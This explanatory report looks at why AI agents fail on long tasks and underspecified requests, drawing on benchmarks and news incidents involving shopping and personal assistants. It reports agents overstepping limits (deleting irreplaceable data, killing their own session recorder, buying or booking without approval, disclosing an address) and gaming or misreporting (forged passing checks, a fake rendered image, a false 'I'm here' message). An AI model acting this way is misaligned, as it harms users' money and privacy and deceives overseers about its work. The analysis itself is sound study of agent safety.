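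Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, were the largest group, at 45% of all mistakes. Only 35% of them were fresh errors, compared with 69% of reasoning errors, 74% of memory errors and 75% of wrong assumptions about tools or the environment. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a program is installed may issue a dozen commands that fail, and correcting them one at a time would leave the false assumption in place.

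Rahman and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that failures start with errors in reasoning and planning and that faulty actions are mostly symptoms. Reasoning and planning errors account for 46% of first mistakes, so more than half are of other kinds. Faulty actions are also so common that those not caused by an earlier mistake make up about 16% of all mistakes.

As a run goes on, a growing share of the agent's mistakes result from earlier ones. Mistakes that did not result from earlier ones made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Checking the agent's assumptions early is therefore likely to prevent more mistakes than checking them near the end.

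### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged the error. When agents did notice, it was usually because an error message had appeared. When nothing had visibly failed, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Agents that notice a mistake do not always recover from it. Agents repairing software overlooked their mistakes 76% of the time but solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the problem and passing tests confirmed the fix. Agents working at the command line usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this lower success rate to weaker feedback. They describe the comparison as directional because the samples were small, and the tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

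These rates greatly affect the chance of completing a long task. In the earlier example of 100 steps with a 1% error rate, correcting nine in ten errors raised the chance of success from 37% to about 90%. Correcting errors as often as the software agents did would raise it only to about 76%, and correcting them at the command-window rate would raise it only to 44%.

Shopping is probably more like the command window than like software repair, because a website may report that a card has failed but won't report that the agent has misread a delivery date. Asking the agent to reconsider may not help much, since *The Horizon Gap* cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. Trying to recover can also cause new damage, like the duplicated actions in UndoBench.

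The failure is rarely visible at the end of a run. In 84% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

### Damage in runs that pass

Agents can also do harm in runs that pass their tests. Rahman and colleagues searched all the runs, including those that had passed, for unsafe actions and found 65. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

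In one run that passed, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. This destroyed weeks of computation. Another agent shut down the process that was recording its own session. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space and cleared things away to keep going.

Sixty-five actions in 2,518 runs is fewer than three per hundred runs, but the true number is uncertain. The two models that assessed the actions disagreed more about safety than about anything else. The search also began with keywords, so it may have missed harmful actions with unexpected wording.

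Some agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended, science-like tasks with no automatic check to expose it. Many errands also lack such a check. If an agent falsely reports that it ordered the shears, the user won't find out until Friday unless they look for the shop's confirmation.

### How a long history can lose a rule

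An agent can also go wrong because it no longer has the user's instructions. Suppose the user adds, "Ask me before you pay for express delivery." The agent then reads dozens of product pages, and the harness replaces the record of its work with a summary that omits this instruction.

The delivery rule has not affected any step so far, so the summary may omit it or soften it to "the user prefers standard delivery", which no longer requires the agent to ask. By Wednesday only express delivery can arrive in time, so the agent pays for it and can't tell from the text it now has that it should have asked.

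Repeated summaries increase the risk, because each one is based on the previous one and can't restore what an earlier one dropped. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping the rule, the rule would survive ten of them only about 60% of the time. Real rates depend on the model and how the user phrased the rule. One assistant deleted much of its user's inbox after losing an instruction this way.

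A larger context window only delays the problem. *The Horizon Gap* separates three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether the system keeps information from one step or session to the next. A task with many steps can fit through a small window if the harness keeps the right information. The harness could store the user's rules separately and repeat them to the model word for word at every step. It could also enforce some rules itself, such as a spending limit, so that they don't depend on the model's memory.

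*The Horizon Gap* concludes that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete. Rahman and colleagues compared four harnesses and found that first mistakes went unnoticed in the same way under all of them. They attribute the differences between harnesses to the tasks. But they ran each harness on different tasks, so their data can't show how much a better harness would help.

### Finding the mistake automatically

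People can't read every step of every run, so Rahman and colleagues tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in failed runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software repair, finding 27% of first mistakes, and GPT-5.5 did best on command-line work, finding 32%. The models were often close. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in nearly half of the software runs, and it found the exact step in 63% of the much shorter biology runs.

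The models found it easier to judge whether a run had failed at all, but they made different kinds of errors. In software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had actually succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of failed runs. Stronger models have come out since, so current models may do better.

The researchers then trained their own checker, Scout, on 1,904 of the labelled runs. Scout is very small by current standards, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It learned first from written explanations of why each step was right or wrong, and then by reinforcement learning.

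Most steps are correct, so a checker that approves every step is usually right but catches no mistakes. If the reward averaged the share of correct steps approved and the share of wrong steps caught, that checker would score 0.5 on a failed run. Rahman and colleagues instead multiplied the two shares, so it scores zero. They also added a smaller reward for judging the whole run correctly, so that Scout could start learning before it could find individual mistakes.

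Scout located mistakes better than the much larger models. The researchers then used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task, keeping the one it rated most likely to be correct. This raised the success rate on 89 command-line tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%, which cut failures almost in half. On 500 software tasks, the rate rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%. In biology, which was not part of Scout's training, it rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

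Choosing among finished attempts suits work that an agent can do in several separate copies. On the birthday errand, several agents could each fill a basket and a checker could choose one before anybody pays. Checking only after the purchases were made would be too late. Rahman and colleagues suggest using a checker during a run, to stop the agent at its first mistake while it can still go back. Their experiments did not test this, and a checker with many false alarms would keep interrupting agents needlessly.

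## Requests that leave requirements unstated

A checker such as Scout can't flag that the sister already owns two pairs of shears if nobody has told it. That fact is missing from the specification, which is all the information the user and the harness give the agent about what the user wants, including limits and permissions. Freelance work is a good place to look for failures caused by such gaps because the client writes a brief and then judges only the finished product.

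### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects from fields such as product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, created the index together. Most projects came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers examples of past work. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do the job, and the product the professional delivered. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project and charged an average of about $630. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

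In one brief, a client asks for a new 3D model of their engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. In another, a client asks for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover the client supplies.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easier because almost all the early work was bad enough to reject. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents improve.

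In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, has since reported 21.25% (51 projects) for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.83% (50 projects) for GPT-6 Astra.

Better harnesses explain some of this progress. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would. The choice of model still mattered a great deal, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests, though it also had three times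 the budget per project.

### Lack of skill or a missing requirement

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the problems that judges saw in the first agents' work. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the products, missing parts 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files 14.8%. Some products had several of these problems.

A longer brief would have prevented few of these failures. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next, which are slips or missing skills. Failures labeled "poor quality" are harder to attribute to a cause, because the label could cover both a childlike drawing and a competent one in a style the client would dislike, but the examples that Mazeika and colleagues describe are mostly childlike.

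Nobody has published how many rejections were caused by something missing from the brief, but the design of the index should make such rejections rare. Freelancers who had already finished the jobs supplied the briefs and files, reviewers followed up when material was missing, and the researchers excluded projects that required talking to the client. Brand and Burnham note that people doing such work often go back and forth to establish the goals, while the agents get a single prompt. The low scores are therefore mostly evidence about skill, and even a perfect score would not show how the same agent would do with a client who had forgotten to mention something.

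Even these briefs leave out the ordinary standards of the trade. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Clients also usually don't think to write that a picture of a design must show what the agent built. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model, then submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a picture of the model.

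A second AI can't yet reliably apply that standard either. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it matched human verdicts on older agents, then tested it on work from newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's products, while people accepted 6.3%. The Center attributes the gap to the judge's limited ability to use professional software, which is needed to open the 3D file and find the fake.

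### Tests that leave something out on purpose

Researchers isolate the effect of missing requirements by removing information from a task that agents can do and letting the agent ask for it. In UserBench (Qian et al., 2025), simulated travellers revealed their preferences gradually and indirectly. The models' answers matched everything the user wanted only about 20% of the time, and even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. Vijayvargiya et al. (2025) shortened descriptions of real software problems to leave out details the agent needed. Letting agents ask questions improved results by up to 74% compared with not asking, but the models had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones.

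*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter version with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, which can be missing facts or ambiguous or contradictory instructions. For example, one request asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can't guess the answers or find them in the files. A language model plays the colleague and gives an answer only when the agent's question targets one of the gaps. Without asking, the reference models solved at most 5% of the tasks.

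The researchers score the questions in two ways. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap. They combine the two in the harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The formula gives a low score to an agent that asks about everything. If an agent asks 50 questions and uncovers four of a task's five gaps, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is under 15%.

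The four models in the study solved most tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but their success rates fell sharply when they had to decide whether to ask for missing details.

| Model | Database tasks: full information | Database tasks: must ask | Database gaps asked about | Software tasks: full information | Software tasks: must ask | Software gaps asked about |
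|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The collapse is partly due to the fact that a task fails if any gap remains. An agent with a 61% chance of catching each of four gaps will catch all four only about 14% of the time, or in a little over a third of tasks if it has three tries. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

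Only about half of the GPT models' questions concerned a real gap in the request, and only 26% of Claude's did on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues describe some agents that never noticed a gap and were confident in a wrong belief, some that recognised their uncertainty but still went wrong, and some whose broad questions didn't clarify the request.

Many of the gaps weren't visible at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in a database task when it could look at the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Similarly, someone ordering a present has no reason to consider whether express delivery is worth $9 until the cheaper option turns out to be too slow. Interviewing users beforehand, as was done briefly before Anthropic's Project Deal, can therefore miss questions that come up only once the agent is working.

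Newer models score far higher on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, where GPT-5.4 has 9.7 points, GPT-6 Astra 65.3, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and Muse Wonder 1.0 79.7. The leaderboard doesn't label its score, so these figures can be compared with each other but not with the table above. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one project on the Remote Labor Index but trails it here with 59.0 points, so asking well seems to be partly a separate skill from doing freelance work.

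However, the setting is favourable to the agent. The harness instructs it to ask a knowledgeable colleague about anything it can't resolve. Every task is missing some information, and the colleague always knows it.

### How often agents ask without a push

Agents ask for clarification much less often when the need for it is less obvious. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared models and harnesses on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. Agents requested clarification at average rates between 8.5% and 10.7% in every harness except NullClaw, where the rate was 26.6%. Largely because of NullClaw, rates varied more between harnesses than between models. *AM-Bench* estimates that answering the agents' questions would raise success rates by about 15 percentage points on tasks where the goal itself was underspecified.

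Agents that ask users more questions don't reliably get better results. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked the most questions, but Gemini 3 Pro gained the most per question on a set of simulated office tasks, where it asked in only 18% of trials. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, because the extra answers filled the context with irrelevant material. Its specially trained model, CLARITI, matched GPT-5's success rate while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

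These tests remove information deliberately, whereas *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets it go missing more naturally. For each of 74 web tasks, such as ordering food or comparing options, a language model played people of different ages, incomes and expertise, who each requested the task in their own words. The agent saw only that request and could ask up to five questions. Across nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instruction and 44% when given a persona's version.

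Of the 1,230 cases where the persona's version scored lower, only 17% lost points solely on requirements the user had never raised. In 60%, the agent worked on what the user had raised but still got something wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to carry what the user said through a long series of actions. But a persona could raise a requirement in very vague terms, so the 60% includes both careless execution and misreadings of vague phrases, and the study doesn't separate the two.

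In another 11% of cases, the agent correctly stopped when the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, but the original scoring program counted the task as unfinished. Such stops made up a fifth of the losses for expert users. For older users, 23% of losses came purely from things they never mentioned, compared with 6% for experts.

Agents asked 609 questions in the experiment, about one for every five runs, and only 24% of them were about something the user had left out. Li and colleagues then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its score on the personas' requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%.

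In that experiment, the agent had to ask its question before it had looked at anything, and HiL-Bench showed that most gaps are hard to see at that stage. Some answers also added constraints that the original task didn't contain, so an agent could lose points for respecting them. These two problems may explain why the result seems to conflict with the gains in the other tests. The experiment is good evidence against requiring a question at the start, but only weak evidence against asking later.

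All these studies used simulated users, which probably makes the agents look better than they are. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with 451 people in which simulated users gave more complete information at the start than real users did.

### Why no request is complete

A user could in principle prevent these problems by writing down every requirement. Economists have long studied why people don't manage that even in contracts, where a lot of money may depend on it. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every circumstance, writing out the foreseeable ones costs more than it saves, and courts can't verify some of what matters, such as whether a designer really tried.

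*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, applied this theory to AI. They consider a robot whose designer rewards it for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in the way, but the reward doesn't mention vases, so the robot has no reason to avoid it. A human worker given the same instructions would walk around the vase, because people understand that a job includes many requirements that nobody states. Law and custom supply these implied terms and punish people who ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers should expect their instructions to be incomplete and build systems that can use the same social norms to fill the gaps.

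The Remote Labor Index uses the standard of a "reasonable client" to fill in requirements that freelance briefs leave unstated. Its judges rejected a ring with crude prongs, for example, by applying a requirement that was not in the brief. Contract law uses similar standards of reasonableness when a document does not address an issue.

An agent can infer from norms what most clients would want, but not what a particular user wants. Users may not know themselves. Someone who asks for "something for a gardener" may discover, on seeing shears next to a ceramic planter, that they wanted something pretty to unwrap. They couldn't have stated this preference in the request, because they formed it by looking at the options. In contract theory, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that when a contract doesn't cover a situation, what matters is who has the right to decide. An approval gate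 leaves that right with the user, and the personas who asked to see a draft first kept it in the same way.

### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule for weighing a question against the interruption is to ask when

p × L > c

A clarifying question is worthwhile when pL > c, where p is the chance that the agent has misread what the user wants, L is what the mistake would cost, and c is what the interruption costs the user. If there is a 10% chance of a $40 mistake, the expected loss is $4, so a question is worthwhile if it costs the user less than $4.

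The rule assumes that the answer will prevent the mistake. If the agent chooses its questions badly and only one answer in four would prevent it, a question is worth $1 instead of $4. How well an agent chooses its questions therefore affects how often it should ask.

The rule also assumes that the agent knows p, the chance of a misreading, and it fails when the agent doesn't. Suppose a question costs the user $1, a misreading costs $40, and the true chance of a misreading is 10%, but the agent estimates 2%. It calculates an expected loss of 80 cents and goes ahead without asking. Over a hundred such errands, the user loses about $400 to mistakes that $100 worth of questions would have prevented. If the agent instead estimates 10% when the true chance is 1%, its questions cost the user $100 over a hundred errands and prevent about $40 in mistakes.

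The worst case is an agent that has not noticed the gap. Its p is zero, so under the rule it should act however large L is. Trinh and colleagues found such confident wrong beliefs, and the agents in the Princeton study were similarly poor at telling their failures from their successes. A modest improvement in self-knowledge would not be enough for expensive decisions. If a question costs $1 and a mistake costs $40, the agent should ask whenever p exceeds 2.5%. If the mistake costs $4,000, the threshold is 0.025%, and no current test shows that an agent can tell a risk of that size from one ten times smaller.

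Steps that could do serious harm or can't be undone are therefore better left to a fixed approval gate. Estimates of p are more useful for the many small choices along the way, where a mistake does little harm and constant questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

An agent can also state its assumption instead of asking a question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague requests into those that ask, those that state an assumption and carry on, and those that show no sign of noticing the vagueness. A stated assumption ("I took it that she doesn't own shears") takes the user a few seconds to read and involves no waiting. For a purchase, the agent has to state the assumption before it pays, and it can do so only if it realises that it has assumed something.

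### Stronger models and stored history

One argument is that this problem will fade because better models will know more about what people usually want, and agents that have worked for someone for years will have a record of their tastes. Users would then not need to write long requests or answer the agent's questions.

There is good evidence that models can get better at handling unstated requirements. The rise from 9.7 to 65.3 points between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra is very large, and agents can learn when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on Ask-F1. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked questions about 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. HiL-Bench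 may understate what stronger models can do alone, because it excludes any gap that an agent could fill by guessing. Many gaps in ordinary requests are easy to guess, since almost everyone wants, for example, a present delivered with all its parts.

The evidence on personal information is less encouraging. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each persona's full profile of 37 attributes, such as age, income and preferences. The agent adjusted the length of its answers to the reader, but the share of requirements it met fell by 2.7 percentage points on information tasks. The share rose by 2.8 points on action tasks, which was within the margin of error. The study tested only one model, though, and used profiles rather than years of purchases and messages.

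Examples of past work might convey taste better than a profile does. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tried this on its own work. Given many examples of the group's house style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where the staff designer made a simple one. The best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work, and they did worst where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including those two, met the employee standard.

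Stronger models will probably fill most of the gaps that require only common sense, and a long user history should help with stable tastes. Neither will supply a fact that someone knows but hasn't recorded, or a preference the user hasn't formed yet. An order history might show two earlier purchases of shears, but if the user's sister bought them herself, the agent will find out only by asking.

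## Personal assistants that shop, book and send messages

Shopping is a good test of whether an agent can find out what someone wants, because many customers start with only a rough idea. In November 2026, Visa published a test in which 22 models from 12 AI labs each attempted 15 shopping tasks three times. The tasks included choosing a television, a laptop and a personal care appliance. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and even the best models failed almost a fifth.

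In the television task, the customer mentions a membership with a supplier and a brand that a relative recommended, but leaves out the budget, the video formats the set must support and what they need for gaming. The model has to find these out, then choose a set or, if nothing suitable is available, decide not to buy.

A run passes only if the model uncovers every requirement and makes the right decision. Visa included the first condition so that lucky guesses wouldn't count. A model that picks the right television without asking about gaming fails, even though the customer would be happy with it.

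Pass rates ranged from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. Models passed all three attempts at a task 34.2% of the time. That figure would have been about 19% if every model had the same chance of passing every task, so some failures were consistent and others erratic, as in the customer-service tests.

The model still made a purchase in 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs. Visa's figure combines purchases of unsuitable products with purchases made before the model had uncovered every requirement, so at most 23% of runs, and probably fewer, would have left a customer with the wrong product. The other failed runs, about 20% of all runs, ended without a purchase and would have taken up the customer's time without spending any money.

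Visa also reports that the five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, while the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Some gap was inevitable because passing a run partly depends on uncovering the requirements. *EComAgentBench* (2026), a shopping test with 662 tasks, gives better evidence that unstated requirements are the difficulty. Seven models averaged 51.8% accuracy when a request left at most one requirement unstated, but 27.2% when it left three or more unstated. Adding explicitly stated requirements had no such effect. However, almost every model looked up the customer's profile but failed to use the information in it, and models that asked questions early did no better on unstated requirements.

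Visa has a commercial interest in the finding that agents are promising but unreliable. It sells payment services for agents under the name Visa Intelligent Commerce, and in its announcement it presents them as an answer to low consumer trust. In a survey that Visa (2026) published two months earlier, 61% of respondents said they would trust Visa to handle payments by agents. However, the test stops before checkout, so Visa's products could not affect the scores, and anyone can try the tasks online.

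### Five presents with real money

In *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026), Reuters reporters tested the part that Visa left out. They gave Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, $200 to buy presents for five fictional relatives, with a delivery deadline of November 23.

Muse asked about the recipients, suggested presents and requested approval before completing purchases. It bought five items within the budget, including a pillow for $32.64 and headphones for $33.73. Two arrived on time, two came a day late, and one still had not arrived a week after the deadline, when the article appeared. Muse also tried and failed 11 times to complete a purchase. Some shops block outside agents, and others require the customer to log in or finish the order on the shop's site.

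The assistant's choices were reasonable but narrow. It set a $60 limit for athletic shoes and suggested only one brand until the reporters told it to spend more, although other brands sell plenty of shoes for less than $60.

Shopping agents sometimes fail because of the shop's website. An agent may be able to reach and read a page that lacks the information it needs to decide. If the page doesn't give a delivery date, for example, no agent can tell from it whether an item will arrive by Friday. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) therefore proposes a test that keeps the agent's task fixed and varies the merchant.

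The approval gate worked in this test, and Muse bought nothing without the reporters' agreement. Several users of Muse and other assistants have had worse results.

### Gates that watch only one way of spending

An approval gate needs a rule for which actions require a person's consent. That rule is part of the specification, and it can be as incomplete as a user's shopping request.

Annica Benning returned a swimsuit and asked an agent from the startup Instinct to show her alternatives from the same site, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. The agent chose a bikini and sent her a link to approve the purchase. She says she never approved it, but the agent bought the bikini anyway, and she couldn't cancel the order. She says this happened because the approval link applied to credit cards, while the agent paid with store credit from the return. The story includes no response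 from Instinct.

Requiring approval for card payments is presumably meant to prevent unapproved spending, but it doesn't cover other ways to pay. An agent could bypass the requirement without trying to, for example by using store credit for an exchange because that is a sensible way to pay.

The same agent booked Benning a table at a New York restaurant, although it had information that she had other plans that evening. The booking was free, but the restaurant charged $50 a person for no-shows. At her request, the agent asked the restaurant to waive the fee, and the restaurant agreed.

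Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a San Francisco startup, asked an agent made by Tasklet to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which relays the story from the New York Times, mentions no limit on the fee and no approval step before the agent made the deal. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions, and that his company doesn't recommend using agents for shopping yet. An agent can agree to a price in a message before any card is used, so a check at payment may come too late.

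Muse also booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to an internal post by a Meta employee that Reuters reviewed. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, which carries the Reuters investigation, doesn't say what the employee had asked for or why the approval step failed. Meta called the cases Reuters raised "isolated incidents" and said it continuously updates its protections. Before the launch, Muse had changed a user's password without permission in tests, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. Meta says it delayed the release by several months to get the product right.

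A better rule would require approval for anything that spends the user's money or credit, or commits them to paying later. This rule is harder to enforce because ordinary software can recognise a card charge every time, but deciding whether a message to a conference organiser amounts to a promise to pay takes judgment, and a model will sometimes get it wrong. Designers can combine a fixed rule for each known way of paying with a model that looks for other commitments.

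### Access that serves a second purpose

Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, had two agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot service. He gave one, "Personal CFO", read-only access to his bank accounts and connected the other, "Chief of Staff", to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Personal CFO posted his account balances, the costs of a house project and his regular bills to the team's Slack. Mac later wrote that the agent had handled an ambiguous instruction badly. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had confused chat groups with similar names. Mac said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

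Read-only access prevented the agent from moving Mac's money, as intended, but did not limit where the agent could send what it had read. Mac thought he had separated his personal and work affairs, but giving the agents different names and jobs did not stop Personal CFO from posting to the work chat.

Meta's Muse misused information in a similar way when Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's account. A buyer asked whether the keyboard was still available, and Muse immediately replied that it was. After they agreed on a price, Muse sent him Robb's address. Several hours later the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and he left after 20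 minutes. An hour later Muse sent an apology written as if from Robb, claiming he had got tied up.

Robb didn't know about the sale until Muse told him late that night that it had gone wrong. In screenshots described in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Muse said its automatic reply had claimed he was available when he wasn't. Robb told it not to agree to a pickup again without checking with him, a requirement he hadn't stated until the harm made it obvious.

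Robb says he entered his address as the pickup location but never allowed Muse to give it to buyers, and that Muse accepted low offers without asking him. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta contacted him to discuss what had happened. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, Meta's public position is that Robb had authorised Muse to send messages for him and that nobody had broken any privacy rules.

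Both accounts could be accurate. Muse had some reason to share the pickup address, since a buyer would eventually need it. A friend selling the keyboard for Robb would also have shared it at some point, but only after asking him whether the price was acceptable and when he would be home. The "I'm here" message was a different kind of failure because it was false, regardless of Robb's permission to send messages.

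### One permission for many actions

Muse has an approval system called Sentinel, which SiliconANGLE describes as a separate component between the agent and the outside world that the agent can't override. Before Muse acts, Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises the action. If there is one, the action goes ahead; otherwise, Sentinel prompts the user for approval.

This design avoids repeating the same question, but a lot then depends on how broad the first permission is. If Robb's consent to sending messages became a policy, it could have covered the messages that accepted the offer, disclosed his address and claimed he was at home. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* draws the same distinction between permission for a task and approval of each action. It adds that only a log or an explanation from Meta could establish why Muse treated the pickup as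 approved.

Permissions that covered the content and consequences of messages would have protected Robb better. He could have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard freely, but required it to ask before accepting a price, giving out his address or agreeing to a time. Few users would think to write those rules for a keyboard sale, so the developer would have to supply them as defaults.

Permissions that a user grants during setup can also give an agent more access than the user expects. A Meta employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had never connected to it. Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit research group, to reproduce the problem. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots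 with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In tests on an iPhone, Muse did not get the messages.

Meta replied that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That is consistent with the tests, but someone who lets an assistant see notifications may not realise that these include the text of private messages. In November Apple restricted the use of accessibility tools on Macs and added permissions designed for agents. Operating systems can enforce such limits whatever the agent's developer decides.

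### A rule the agent could forget

Some safeguards exist only as an instruction to the model. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used an agent called OpenClaw to manage her email and told it to ask for confirmation before acting. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox. When Yue gave it access to her real inbox, it lost the instruction and began deleting her email, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

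Yue called it a "rookie mistake", as 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent* reported. She had first tried the assistant on a separate inbox, which few users do, but that trial could not show what would happen once a longer history had pushed the rule out of the agent's context.

The harness or the email service could have required the user to confirm before the agent deleted more than a few messages, or kept deleted mail in a folder for 30 days. The first measure limits how much the agent can delete without approval and the second gives the user time to notice the deletions, though neither makes the agent better at managing email.

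### When the user approves too easily

Even when an agent asks for approval before the right actions, the safeguard depends on how carefully the user reviews the request. Techlicious cites Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions may have been fine, but someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

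If a gate covers a share g of the harmful actions an agent would take, and the user recognises and refuses a share d of those, the gate stops a share g × d. If it covers 90% of them and the user catches 80% of those, it stops 72%, and perfect attention would raise that only to 90%. Extending the gate to every action would raise g to 100%, but if the extra prompts tire the user until d falls to 60%, the gate stops only 60%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how adding prompts can make a user less safe.

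How well users can check an agent's work also depends on what it shows them. A confirmation screen with the items, the amount and the card would let the buyer of the birthday present notice two pairs of shears or a total of $71. People are most useful as checkers when they know something the agent doesn't. When Shalini Dinesh, a mother in Austin, used Muse to organise her son's birthday party, it merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest. She caught the mistake by reading the list.

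Spending limits, such as those Walmart offers, protect inattentive customers. *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reports that customers approve each purchase by default, and that Walmart can still ask for approval below the cap. Walmart's rules also bar agents from obtaining card details or changing payment methods, and require them to use only the information needed for the task. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reports that Muse could shop there from November 24, with a purchase history that shows which orders an agent placed. Walmart can enforce the spending limit itself because it processes the order, but it has much less control over what an agent does with a customer's information elsewhere.

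### Who pays for a wrong purchase

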